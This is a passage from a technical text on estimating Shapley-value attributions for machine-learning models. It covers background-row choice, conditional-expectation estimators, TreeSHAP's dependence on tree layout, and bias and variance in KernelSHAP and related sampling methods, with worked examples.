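An average can also hide positive and negative attributions that cancel out. Merrick and Taly explained a model's low income prediction for a well-educated person. Compared with the whole data set, education had an attribution of −0.01. They then took the attributions from comparisons with single background rows and grouped them by similarity. Education's attribution was −0.47 in a group with 2% of the rows and +0.08 in another with 28%. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals, although it had the largest attribution of any feature in more than 60% of the single comparisons.

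Drawing values uniformly from each feature's range, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko's target requires, is not neutral either. For the same well-educated person, this gave capital gains an attribution of −0.79, far larger in magnitude than that of any other feature. The person had no capital gains, like more than 90% of the people in the data. But a uniform draw is almost never exactly zero, so the calculation compared this person with a population in which nearly everyone had capital gains.

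### How many background rows are enough

Once the user has chosen a comparison group, they usually draw K rows from it at random. If the one-to-one comparisons have standard deviation s, their average over K rows typically differs from the average over the whole group by about s/√K, so halving the error takes four times as many rows.

In the loan example, suppose time in the job has a standard deviation of 3 years among all applicants. With 100 background rows, the background mean is typically off by 0.3 years and the attribution by 0.6 points. With 10 rows, the attribution is typically off by 1.9 points, nearly as much as its correct value of 2, and about one sample in seven gives it the wrong sign.

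More coalitions would not help, because in a linear model a feature contributes the same amount in every order. A single order gives the exact attribution for the chosen rows, and a million orders give the same number. For models in general, if an estimator averages over m random orders and evaluates every coalition on the same K rows, its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i)=\frac{s_i^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_i^2}{m}$$

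where σᵢ² is the variance that comes from picking one order at random, for a given set of rows. Raising m shrinks only the part due to the orders. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's algorithm has no such floor, because it draws a new comparison row with every order.

Merrick and Taly build a confidence interval in the same way. They pair each background row with its own random sample of orders, compute N attributions, and report the mean plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation divided by √N. The interval accounts for both kinds of noise as long as the estimate for each row is unbiased and the orders do not depend on the rows. In the bicycle model, the hour of the day had an attribution of −10 rentals when estimated from 100 random rows, with an interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval was narrower, from 0.0 to 5.1. A user who saw only the −10 would probably have concluded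 that the hour lowered the prediction.

One hundred rows is nevertheless a common choice, partly because of software. The shap package, which implements SHAP, warns that larger backgrounds could be slow. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2023 description of the package that says some of its explainers, including the one for trees, cut any larger background to 100 random rows. Someone who supplies 10,000 rows should check how many the software uses.

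In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) used intensive-care records to test how much the choice of 100 rows can matter. They trained a small neural network on 31,442 hospital admissions to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. They then drew 100 random backgrounds at each of several sizes, from 100 to 1,000 rows, and used each one to explain the predictions for 13,476 other admissions. The variance across backgrounds in the attribution to age, summed over these admissions, was 153 with 100 rows, 22 with 500 and 11 with 1,000.

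The s/√K rule implies that the variance should fall tenfold between 100 and 1,000 rows. Across the 21 variables in Yuan and colleagues' table, it fell by a factor of 5 for heart rate, 23 for sodium and 13 for the median variable. This agrees reasonably well with the rule, given that they measured the variance of absolute attributions and used DeepSHAP, which is an approximation. The order of the variables still changed somewhat between backgrounds of 1,000 rows. Yuan and colleagues recommend using as many rows as the budget allows. Computing time grows in proportion to K, so a trial with 100 rows gives a good idea of how long a larger background would take.

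### Thinned and clustered backgrounds

A well-chosen small background can be as accurate as a larger random one. Baniecki and colleagues propose a procedure called "compress then explain", which uses the kernel thinning algorithm to pick a small subset of real rows that resembles the full data as closely as possible. The measure of resemblance is the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest gap between a function's average over the subset and its average over the full data, across a large family of smooth functions. Since v(S) is also an average over background rows, a subset with a small discrepancy should give nearly the right v(S). They prove a worst-case bound on the error in v(S) that is proportional to the discrepancy.

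They tested the procedure on neural networks for five data sets, repeating each comparison 33 times and measuring error against attributions computed from the full validation data. On Give Me Some Credit, a public set of borrower records, thinning reduced KernelSHAP's average error by 39% compared with the same number of random rows. Across the five data sets and four estimators, the reductions ranged from about 20% to 45%. By the s/√K rule, cutting the error by 40% with random rows alone would take 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many of them, which fits their report that thinning reduces model evaluations by a factor of two to three. Picking 128 rows out of 20,000 took less than a second.

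Hwang and colleagues found a smaller advantage when they tried thinning on Give Me Some Credit with other models. They measured the straight-line distance between each vector of attributions and the one computed from the full training data. Depending on the model, the average distance was 0.006 to 0.009 for thinned backgrounds and 0.006 to 0.010 for random ones. Thinning takes little enough computation to be worth trying, but the gain evidently depends on the model and the error measure.

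For large problems, the shap documentation suggests a different shortcut, summarising the background with K-means. K-means groups similar rows into K clusters and replaces each cluster with its centre. KernelSHAP then weights each centre by the size of its cluster. Repeated runs of K-means tend to produce nearly the same centres, so the attributions hardly change.

Replacing background rows with k-means centres can bias attributions, because each centre is an average of rows, and a model's output for an average row generally differs from its average output over the rows. For example, if a model has one feature and f(x) = x², and the background has two rows with values 0 and 2, the average output is (0 + 4)/2 = 2, so the correct attribution for x = 3 is 9 − 2 = 7. K-means with one cluster puts the centre at 1, where the output is 1, so the attribution is 9 − 1 = 8 on every run. For a smooth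 function of one feature, the gap is roughly half the second derivative times the variance within the cluster, which here is ½ × 2 × 1 = 1. A linear model has no such gap, and more clusters narrow it for other models because each cluster covers a smaller range.

Hwang and colleagues measured this gap on 9,000 records from Give Me Some Credit, comparing backgrounds of 100 centres or rows with a reference that used all 36,000 training rows. Their budget covered every coalition here, so coalition sampling added no error. The mean distance from the reference was 0.026 to 0.051 for K-means and 0.006 to 0.010 for random rows. For some of the neural networks, part of the distance may come from slight differences in the model's reconstructed output between the sampled runs and the reference run. The decision tree's output did not differ in this way, and its top three features differed from the reference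 in 89% of comparisons with K-means, 16% with thinning and 6% with random rows.

Hwang and colleagues prefer to say that K-means has a different target, since its attributions may be exactly right for a comparison with 100 weighted centres. Some users may be content with that comparison. For anyone who wants a comparison with actual borrowers, the attributions contain an error that rerunning the explanation will not reveal, though recomputing a few explanations with the full background will. Merrick and Taly also use K-means, but they avoid this problem by clustering the attributions after computing them row by row, so the overall average is still the marginal attribution.

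Whoever picks the sample, by whatever method, can slant the result.

### Two errors in estimating conditional expectations

The conditional version needs rows that share x's values for the present features, and even a representative set of rows may contain few or none. A bank is unlikely to have a second customer with the same credit score and an income of exactly $112,643. An exact calculation needs an average over matching cases for every coalition except the empty and the full one, or 1,022 averages for ten features.

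Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, divide the resulting error into two parts. Let v̂_N be a method's estimate of the value function from N rows, v̂_∞ the estimate the same method would reach with unlimited rows, and v the true conditional value function. Then

$$\phi(\hat v_N)-\phi(v)=\underbrace{\phi(\hat v_N)-\phi(\hat v_\infty)}_{\text{observation bias}}+\underbrace{\phi(\hat v_\infty)-\phi(v)}_{\text{structural bias}}$$

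*Observation bias* comes from having too few relevant rows. It includes ordinary variation between data sets, so the term is broader than statistical bias. *Structural bias* comes from a wrong assumption about how the features are related, and adding rows does not remove it. Both are forms of data error in the four-part account of the gap.

In their example of observation bias, the model is f(x₁, x₂) = 10x₂, and the two features are independent, each with a standard normal distribution. The data consist of 100 rows, including an outlier at (5, 1), and the goal is to explain the outlier's prediction of 10. The simplest method averages the output over the rows that match the outlier exactly on the present features. Only the outlier has X₁ = 5, so the method estimates v({1}) as 10. The true value is 0, because X₁ carries no information about X₂.

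| | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True conditional values | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Exact matching on 100 rows | about 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | about 5 | about 5 |

The estimated attribution for feature 1 is ½(10 − 0) + ½(10 − 10) = 5, so half the credit goes to a feature that the model ignores and that is unrelated to the one it uses. The attributions still sum to 10, so an additivity check would not catch the error.

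The same thing happens with any model when x is one of the rows and no other row shares any of its feature values. Exact matching then returns f(x) for every coalition except the empty one, and all d features receive equal shares. Zhao and colleagues assign exact matching a structural bias of zero, arguing that it converges to the true conditional expectation as the data grow. That is correct for features with a limited number of values. With continuous features, as in their own example, the chance of a second row at exactly 5 is zero no matter how many rows are collected, so the error of 5 would remain.

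An example of structural bias uses two features that measure the same thing in different units, with X₁ = 2X₂ and both means equal to 0. The models 10x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 19x₂ then both equal 21x₂ on every row that can occur, so both predict 21 for the row (2, 1). If the analyst assumes that the features are independent, the resulting marginal attributions are 20 and 1 for the first model, and 2 and 19 for the second. The conditional attributions are 10.5 for each feature in both models. The marginal attributions are wrong only as estimates of the conditional ones.

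Nobody can measure structural bias directly on real data, since that would require the true conditional distributions. As an indirect check, Zhao and colleagues train a classifier to tell real rows from the combined rows that an assumption produces, and count how many of the combined rows it labels unreal. At their chosen threshold, drawing absent features without regard to the present ones gave 54% unreal rows on bicycle-rental data and 45% on census data. A fixed baseline row gave 67% and 76%, and uniform draws gave 87% and 90%. A high rate suggests that the assumption is poor, but it doesn't determine the error in the attributions, which also depends on the model's outputs for the unreal rows.

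### Matching, distribution models and learned estimators

Every practical method for estimating v(S) must use information from rows that do not match x exactly. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) sorts the methods into six classes. Four generate values for the absent features and average the model's outputs. The other two train a regression model to predict the output from the present features alone. One of the first four assumes independence, so it returns the marginal v(S), which is a biased estimate of the conditional v(S) when features are dependent.

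*Approximate matching* gives every row a weight according to its similarity to x. In the version that Aas and colleagues developed, the weight depends on the distance D between the row and x on the present features, scaled to allow for the features' variances and correlations:

$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth σ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. A very large σ weights all rows equally, which is the same as assuming independence, while a very small one amounts to exact matching. In the outlier example, suppose the nearest other row is 2.5 standard deviations away and the bandwidth is half a standard deviation. That row gets a weight of about 0.000004, against 1 for the outlier, so the attribution for feature 1 is still close to 5. Increasing σ would bring in more rows, but the weighted data would then reflect less of any real dependence between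 the features. The problem gets worse as the number of present features grows, because fewer rows are close to x on all of them.

*Parametric models* assume a particular form for the joint distribution. If the features have a joint normal distribution with means μ and covariance matrix Σ, the absent features given the present ones are also normal, with mean

$$\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S-\mu_S)$$

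A normal model uses all the rows to estimate μ and Σ, so a lone outlier has less influence. With 100 rows like those in the outlier example, the model would give feature 1 an attribution of about 1 on average, compared with 5 from exact matching, and the typical scatter between data sets would be 2. With 10,000 rows, the attribution would be very close to the correct value of 0.

Assuming a parametric distribution for the features introduces structural bias when the assumption is wrong. Suppose X₁ is standard normal, X₂ is its square, and the model is f = x₂. For the row (2, 4), knowing either feature is enough to determine that the output is 4. The average output is 1, so the features should split the difference of 3 equally and receive 1.5 each. But the two features are uncorrelated, which makes them independent under a normal distribution fitted to the features. Feature 1 therefore receives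 0 and feature 2 receives the full 3, however much data the analyst collects. Copula models are more flexible because they describe each feature's own distribution separately from the dependence between features. A Gaussian copula would still fail here because it allows only one particular form of dependence.

*Generative models* are usually neural networks that learn to produce plausible values for the absent features. *Regression methods* instead train a model to estimate v(S) directly, which works because the conditional expectation minimizes squared error. One can train a separate model for each coalition or, as Frye and colleagues did, a single surrogate model that accepts any coalition, with mask values in place of the absent features. The surrogate's accuracy depends on whether one network can learn all the coalitions.

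Olsen and colleagues compared the six classes in simulations. They began with a simple, interpretable predictive model and gradually made it more complex, while varying the strength of the dependence between features and the number of training rows. They also applied the methods to real data sets from a public repository. Parametric methods were generally the most accurate when their assumed distribution was correct or nearly correct. When the distribution was unknown, the best choices were generative models and regression models of the same form as the model being explained.

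The parametric methods depend on an assumption about the data's distribution, which is a serious limitation. In a simulation, the researchers choose the distribution and know whether the assumption holds. An analyst with real data can rarely be sure, which is presumably why Olsen and colleagues recommend the other two classes in that case. Regression methods are often slow to train but then explain each prediction quickly, so they suit someone with many predictions to explain. Methods that generate values tend to train faster but take longer to explain each prediction.

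| Method | Main risk with few rows | What unlimited rows cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Independence (marginal draws) | Small; random error of order 1/√K | Any dependence between the features |
| Exact matching | Severe; the row being explained may be its own only match | Nothing for features with few possible values; the lack of matches for continuous ones |
| Approximate matching | High when many features are present | A bandwidth that stays too wide, or an unsuitable measure of similarity |
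| Normal or copula model | Moderate | A wrong form of dependence |
| Generative or regression model | High in sparse regions of the data | Poor training, or a model too simple for the task |

Zhao and colleagues' experiments show how learned methods behave when data are scarce. They explained models of bicycle rentals and census income using random samples of 10 to 10,000 rows, and compared the attributions with those from the whole training set. The marginal version stabilized at about 1,000 rows. The surrogate model needed far more, and on the census data its error at 10,000 rows was still much higher than the marginal version's. This comparison covers only observation bias, so it does not mean that the marginal version was closer to the true conditional values.

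Even a large training set leaves sparse regions. In another test, the researchers added a feature of pure noise, which was usually near 0 but near 10 in one row out of a thousand. Although they trained the surrogate on all the data, it still gave the noise feature substantial credit in the rows where the noise was near 10, much as exact matching does in the outlier example. People with unusual values are therefore the most likely to receive a distorted explanation, and they may also be the most likely to ask for an explanation.

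The surrogate did better on structural bias. The researchers gave the census model weekly working time twice, once in hours and once in minutes. Methods that assumed the features were independent gave all the credit to hours. The surrogate split the credit unequally between the two, whereas the true conditional values would have split it equally.

### Why TreeSHAP can depend on the layout of a tree

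TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree models, has two modes. The *path-dependent* mode needs no background data because it uses the number of training rows that passed through each branch. The algorithm follows the branch that matches x when a split uses a present feature. When a split uses an absent feature, it follows both branches and averages their results, weighted by each branch's share of the training rows.

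The calculation is meant to approximate the conditional expectation, but its weights come from the tree, not from rows that match x. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) points out that it implicitly assumes the features used for splitting are independent of the remaining ones. It also loses detail, because if a tree splits feature 1 at 10, the algorithm treats a row with X₁ = 8 only as a row with X₁ below 10 when it weights the later branches.

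The AND model shows what can go wrong. In the earlier data, (1, 1) and (0, 0) each make up 45% of the rows, and the two mixed combinations make up 5% each. The prediction to explain is 1, for x = (1, 1). One tree can split on x₁ first and then, if x₁ = 1, on x₂. Another can split on x₂ first and then on x₁. Both trees compute AND, so they give the same output for every input.

With x₁ at the root, half the rows go to the branch x₁ = 1, and 90% of those have x₂ = 1. If only feature 1 is present, the algorithm follows x to the branch x₁ = 1 and averages over x₂ there, which gives 0.9. If only feature 2 is present, it takes both root branches with weight ½ each and reaches an output of 1 in only one, which gives 0.5.

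| Calculation | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, x₁ at the root | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.475 | 0.075 |
| Path-dependent, x₂ at the root | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Conditional | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Marginal | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.275 | 0.275 |

The feature at the root receives more than six times as much credit as the other, and switching the order of the splits reverses the result. This happens because the 0.9 is a conditional value and the 0.5 is a marginal one. The path-dependent mode mixes the two value functions in a way that depends on the order of the splits, so its attributions here match neither the conditional nor the marginal ones, even though those two happen to agree.

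*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) proves that path-dependent attributions can differ between trees that compute the same function, whereas marginal and conditional attributions cannot. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives a worse case than the AND example, in which two trees make identical predictions but the path-dependent mode gives the same feature a positive attribution in one and a negative attribution in the other. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) analyses the bias of TreeSHAP and proposes tree-specific estimators that approximate the conditional values more closely.

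The other mode, labeled "interventional" in the software, computes exact marginal attributions relative to a set of background rows. Its results do not depend on the layout of the tree, and it samples no coalitions. The remaining error comes from the choice and number of background rows.

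## Sampling coalitions: biased and unbiased estimators of Shapley values

The value function and the background rows determine the value v(S) of every coalition, and therefore the exact Shapley values. Estimators of the Shapley values differ in which coalitions they sample and how they turn the coalition values into attributions. Any error from the background rows passes through every estimator unchanged.

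### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling follows the order formula directly. It draws a random order of the d features, adds them one at a time, and records how much v changes at each step. One pass gives a contribution for every feature and requires d + 1 values of v. Two of these, v(∅) and v(D), are the same in every pass.

The proof that this is unbiased takes two lines. Let Δᵢ(O) be the contribution of feature i in order O. All d! orders are equally likely, so

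$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i(O)]=\sum_{O}\frac{1}{d!}\,\Delta_i(O)=\phi_i$$

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\Delta_i(O_j)\Big]=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i(O_j)]=\phi_i$$

The second line holds as long as each order is uniformly random, even if the orders are not independent of each other. The estimates also add up to the right total, v(D) − v(∅), on every run. A feature that never changes v gets an estimate of exactly zero.

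The drawback is that each value v(S) contributes to at most two attributions in a pass, those of the feature just added and the feature added next. KernelSHAP, by contrast, uses every sampled coalition to estimate all d attributions.

### KernelSHAP and the inverse of an estimated matrix

KernelSHAP relies on a result that game theorists proved in 1988. Suppose we approximate v by an additive function, which gives each feature a fixed coefficient and predicts v(S) as v(∅) plus the coefficients of the features in S. We require the coefficients to sum to v(D) − v(∅), and choose them to minimize the squared error over all the other coalitions, with weights

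$$\mu(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

The best coefficients are then exactly the Shapley values, even if v is far from additive.

The solution has a closed form. Write a coalition as a column z of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each present feature, and draw z with probability proportional to μ. Define A = E[zzᵀ] and b = E[z(v(z) − v(∅))]. Then

$$\phi=A^{-1}\Big(b-\mathbf 1\,\frac{\mathbf 1^\top A^{-1}b-v(D)+v(\varnothing)}{\mathbf 1^\top A^{-1}\mathbf 1}\Big)$$

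where **1** is a column of ones. The fraction adjusts the coefficients so that they have the required total.

KernelSHAP draws m coalitions and replaces A and b with the sample averages Â and b̂. Both averages are unbiased, but the mean of Â⁻¹b̂ generally differs from A⁻¹b because inversion is nonlinear. For example, if a number â is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, its mean is 1, but the mean of 1/â is (2 + 0.67)/2 ≈ 1.33. KernelSHAP is still consistent, because Â and b̂ converge to A and b as m grows.

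This comparison makes the bias look worse than it is, because the errors in Â and b̂ largely cancel. To see how, mark each present feature with +½ and each absent feature with −½, and call the resulting column x. Let r(S) be the part of v that the exact Shapley values leave unexplained:

$$r(S)=v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i$$

Substituting this into the regression gives

$$\hat\phi-\phi=\hat G\,\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m x_j\,r(S_j)$$

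where the matrix Ĝ depends on the sampled coalitions only through the products xⱼxⱼᵀ. If v is additive, r is zero and the estimate is exact as soon as the sample determines the coefficients. Otherwise, the bias arises because Ĝ and the average it multiplies come from the same sample and vary together. With a fixed G in place of Ĝ, the errors would average to zero.

### Is the bias large enough to matter?

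Covert and Lee could not establish theoretically whether KernelSHAP was biased, so they ran a 250-run experiment on census data. The bias there was negligible, and they found the same pattern with more predictions and two other data sets.

Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, answered the theoretical question by pointing out that the sample may not determine the coefficients. However many coalitions the algorithm draws, it may draw the same few repeatedly. The design matrix is then singular, so the regression has no unique solution and the estimator has no well-defined average. This is a valid objection to calling KernelSHAP unbiased, but the probability of a singular matrix falls exponentially as m grows, and the argument does not cover samples that do determine the coefficients.

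A small game shows that bias remains in those samples too. Suppose v is 1 when features 1, 2 and 3 are all present and 0 otherwise, so feature 4 has no effect. The exact attributions are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). Three coalitions can be enough to fit the regression, since the four coefficients must sum to 1. If the sample is {1}, {2} and {3}, v is 0 for all three coalitions and the attributions are (0, 0, 0, 1). If the sample is their complements, {2, 3, 4}, {1, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 4}, v is again 0 for all three, but the attributions are (1, 1, 1, −2). These two samples are equally likely, and feature 4's average attribution over them is −½ instead of 0.

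Other samples offset most of this. About 53% of samples of three coalitions do not determine the fit. Over the rest, feature 4's average attribution is −1/140 (about −0.007), with a standard deviation of 0.55. The squared bias is about a six-thousandth of the variance, so 250 runs can easily fail to reveal the bias.

With larger samples, the bias matters even less. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, split the error of a slightly penalized KernelSHAP into two parts, an average of mean-zero terms and a remainder. When the number of sampled coalitions, m, is large, their bound on the remainder's mean square falls roughly as 1/m². The bias comes only from the remainder, so it falls at least about as fast as 1/m, whereas the random scatter falls as 1/√m. Quadrupling the number of coalitions therefore halves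 the scatter and cuts the bound on the bias to about a quarter.

Mayer and Wüthrich also proved that KernelSHAP's error approaches a normal distribution, and derived the covariance matrix. They checked the result on a game with four features and

$$v(z)=\exp(-0.5z_1+0.1z_2+0.8z_3-0.2z_4)-1$$

The example is a four-player game with exact Shapley values of −0.6026, 0.1195, 0.9445 and −0.2401. KernelSHAP was run 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes m, from 256 to 65,536, keeping only samples that determined the coefficients. The observed standard deviations fell as 1/√m and closely matched the theoretical formula even at m = 256. That is a large sample for a game with only 16 coalitions, so the example supports the formula but does not show how well it works with hundreds of features and few samples.

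### Why the unbiased version is often less accurate

Because the matrix A depends only on the sampling probabilities, Covert and Lee's *unbiased KernelSHAP* uses its exact value and estimates only b. The formula is linear in b, so the estimator is unbiased. In their census experiment, however, its variance was much higher than that of the original KernelSHAP, and they recommend the original.

An additive game with two features shows why. Let v(S) be the number of features present, so each feature's Shapley value is 1. KernelSHAP recovers these values from a single coalition. If it draws {1}, which has value 1, it attributes 1 to feature 1 and the remaining 1 to feature 2. Unbiased KernelSHAP returns (2, 0) from the same coalition and (0, 2) from {2}. The average of these two estimates is correct, but each estimate is wrong. The unbiased version uses the exact A, so it loses the cancellation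 between the sampling errors in Â and b̂.

Part of this loss is avoidable. *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) considers a version that subtracts an equal share of v(D) − v(∅) for each present feature, then adds the shares back. This version is still unbiased, and it returns (1, 1) every time in the two-feature game. It did better than the original in the paper's experiments, but regression generally did better still.

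### Paired sampling

Paired sampling reduces variance by evaluating each sampled coalition together with its complement. In permutation sampling, this means following each random order with its reverse. The two-feature AND game has only two orders, so a single pair gives the exact Shapley values, (½, ½).

With three features, one order and its reverse are no longer enough to recover the Shapley values. Suppose v is 1 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise, so the last feature added gets all the credit. The order (1, 2, 3) gives (0, 0, 1) and its reverse gives (1, 0, 0). Their average is (½, 0, ½), but each feature's Shapley value is 1/3. Feature 2 gets 0 because it is in the middle of both orders.

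The estimator is still unbiased because each feature is equally likely to be in the middle of a random order. A feature's attribution has variance 1/18 when estimated from one pair and 1/9 when averaged over two independent orders, so pairing halves the variance here for the same number of evaluations.

The difference between two and three features reflects a general property of Shapley values. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, split every value function into an odd part and an even part. Writing Sᶜ for the complement of S,

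$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(S^c)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(S^c)}{2}$$

A value function can be split into an odd part, which changes sign when all present and absent features are swapped, and an even part, which stays the same. The Shapley values provably depend only on the odd part.

The order formula gives a short explanation. Suppose feature i arrives after the features in S. In the reverse order, it arrives after T, which contains all the features except i and those in S. The complement of S is T ∪ {i}, and the complement of S ∪ {i} is T. For an even function, therefore,

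$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=v(T)-v(T\cup\{i\})$$

The contributions in the two orders are equal and opposite, so each pair removes the even part completely.

To see which interactions this removes, let sᵢ be +1 if feature i is present and −1 if it is absent. The two-feature AND is then (1 + s₁)(1 + s₂)/4. Expanding it gives a constant, additive terms and a multiple of s₁s₂, which is the same for a coalition and its complement. The three-feature AND also contains s₁s₂s₃, which changes sign. In general, a product of distinct sᵢ changes sign between a coalition and its complement only if it has an odd number of factors.

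Mayer and Wüthrich prove that pairing also makes KernelSHAP exact when v has no interactions among more than two features, provided that the sampled coalitions uniquely determine the regression coefficients. They show that d − 1 suitable coalitions and their complements are enough. A paired permutation sampler needs only one ordering of the features and its reverse.

### Where KernelSHAP's remaining bias comes from

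The error formula for KernelSHAP leads to a further result about bias. Replace every coalition in an ordinary, unpaired sample with its complement. Each column xⱼ changes sign, but the products xⱼxⱼᵀ do not, so Ĝ stays the same. If the unexplained part r is even, its values also stay the same. The formula then gives exactly the opposite error:

$$\hat G\,\frac1m\sum_j(-x_j)\,r(S_j^c)=-\,\hat G\,\frac1m\sum_j x_j\,r(S_j)$$

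The two samples are equally likely because μ gives a coalition and its complement the same weight. Their errors cancel, and the bias is zero as long as we consider only samples that determine the coefficients. Pairwise interactions therefore add variance but no bias. For bias to arise, r must contain an odd interaction of three or more features, such as the three-way AND in the four-feature game. (Three features in total are not enough, because their only odd interaction treats all of them alike, and the fixed total then leaves no room for bias.)

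Pairing neither causes this bias nor necessarily removes it. If KernelSHAP draws three coalitions in the four-feature game and adds their complements, feature 4's average attribution is still −1/140. Its standard deviation falls from 0.55 to 0.18, which makes the variance about nine times smaller but requires twice as many evaluations.

Paired permutation sampling would give feature 4 exactly zero. Mayer and Wüthrich prove a more general result for value functions that are sums of parts with no features in common. Each pass of a permutation sampler gives every part the right total credit, so errors can arise only in how that credit is divided within a part. KernelSHAP can spread errors between parts. In their five-feature example, features 1 and 2 interact only with each other. Sampling one order and its reverse gave both features exact attributions, but paired KernelSHAP with 100 random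 samples gave feature 1 an attribution of −0.859 instead of −0.815.

Permutation sampling is not the better choice in general. In a ten-feature exponential game, it had lower variance per paired sample, but each paired sample took 20 evaluations of v, compared with two for KernelSHAP. After adjusting for this difference, Mayer and Wüthrich preferred KernelSHAP.

Pairing is not guaranteed to help for every game either. Covert and Lee prove that it improves unbiased KernelSHAP for the same number of evaluations if the game satisfies a covariance condition, which may not hold. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues note that pairing halves the number of independent coalitions in the regression. In their test with 10,000 evaluations, though, unpaired sampling did worse on every data set.

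### Adding interactions to the regression

A natural way to reduce r is to fit a more flexible function than an additive one. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, add terms for groups of features that are present together. After fitting the coefficients c, they share each group's coefficient equally among its members:

$$\hat\phi_i=\hat c_i+\sum_{T\ni i,\ |T|\ge2}\frac{\hat c_T}{|T|}$$

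In the two-feature AND game, the pair has a coefficient of 1, so each feature gets ½. The method provably recovers the exact Shapley values once the sample covers all coalitions, whichever groups the user includes.

They also prove that paired KernelSHAP already gives the same attributions as paired PolySHAP with every two-feature term, so adding the pairs slows the calculation without changing the answer. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues extend this result to higher orders. They prove that under paired sampling, a fit with all terms up to an odd order k gives the same attributions as one with all terms up to k + 1. After the additive fit, the next useful step is therefore to include groups of three features. With 101 features there are 166,650 such groups, far too many for an ordinary regression on a realistic sample.

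### Choosing which coalitions to draw

KernelSHAP samples very small and very large coalitions most often. With ten features, about 39% of its draws have one or nine features present, and about 7% have five. The weights μ define what the regression should minimize, but coalitions can be sampled with other probabilities because the regression can reweight them.

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, choose coalitions by their *leverage scores*. The leverage score of a row measures how much influence it can have on a regression fit. It would normally take a calculation over all 2^d − 2 rows to find these scores, but Musco and Witter prove that a coalition's score is simply

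$$\ell(S)=\binom{d}{|S|}^{-1}$$

LeverageSHAP therefore draws a coalition size uniformly from 1 to d − 1, then a random coalition of that size. With ten features, each size gets 11% of the draws. The method also uses pairing and avoids drawing the same coalition twice.

A number of evaluations roughly proportional to d log d is provably enough to bring the regression error close to its minimum with high probability. The error in the attributions also depends on how well an additive function can fit v, so the guarantee is weaker for games with strong interactions.

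Musco and Witter compared the methods on eight data sets, using tree models so they could compute exact Shapley values. On crime data from US communities, with ten evaluations per feature, the mean squared error relative to the squared size of the attributions was 0.118 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the optimized version in the shap package, and 0.014 for LeverageSHAP. Across all eight data sets, LeverageSHAP's error was about half that of the package. Pairing alone reduced LeverageSHAP's error by a factor of roughly four or more in every setting they tested, so most of the gain over basic KernelSHAP comes from methods the package already uses.

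The package also evaluates every coalition of a given size when the budget allows. With ten features, 20 evaluations cover all coalitions of sizes one and nine, and another 90 cover sizes two and eight. This removes sampling error for those sizes and leaves the rest of the budget for sizes three to seven.

Chen, Seshadri and colleagues proved the first such guarantees for KernelSHAP itself. Let R measure the part of v that an additive fit cannot explain. For regression with leverage-score sampling, the number of evaluations that ensures an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ is, up to a constant factor,

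$$m\approx\frac{d\,R^2}{\delta\varepsilon^2}+d\log\frac d\delta$$

If an unbiased estimator uses the exact A, the second term disappears, but R must measure all of v after any initial subtraction, not only the unexplained part. The two-feature additive game has the same trade-off. With KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities, the bound is at most about log d times larger than with leverage scores, and for some games it is smaller.

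Chen, Seshadri and colleagues found that leverage scores usually gave the most accurate results in their experiments with tree models. They also constructed a game in which leverage scores did clearly worse than KernelSHAP's probabilities, so no sampling rule is best for every v. A user cannot work out the required m in advance, because R depends on the values of all the coalitions. The guarantees limit the total error without separating bias from variance.

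### A penalty can add a larger bias

KernelSHAP users may encounter another bias besides the regression's small one. Covert and Lee note that the shap package allows an ℓ1 penalty, which adds a term to the regression loss proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The penalty favours solutions in which many coefficients are exactly zero. This makes the result easier to read but can remove small attributions.

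In the simplest case, an ℓ1 penalty moves each coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount and stops at zero. If the amount is 0.05, a feature with a true attribution of 0.03 gets 0 and one with 0.40 gets 0.35. If the attributions must add up to a fixed total, the credit these features lose has to go to others. Sampling more coalitions does not remove this bias if the penalty stays the same, and the zeros may be so stable between runs that they look reliable.

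Chen, Seshadri and colleagues turned the penalty off in their comparison, so their results for the package do not include this bias. Anyone estimating the full set of Shapley values should also turn the penalty off and record the setting, rather than rely on the default in their installed release.

### Fitted proxies and how to correct them

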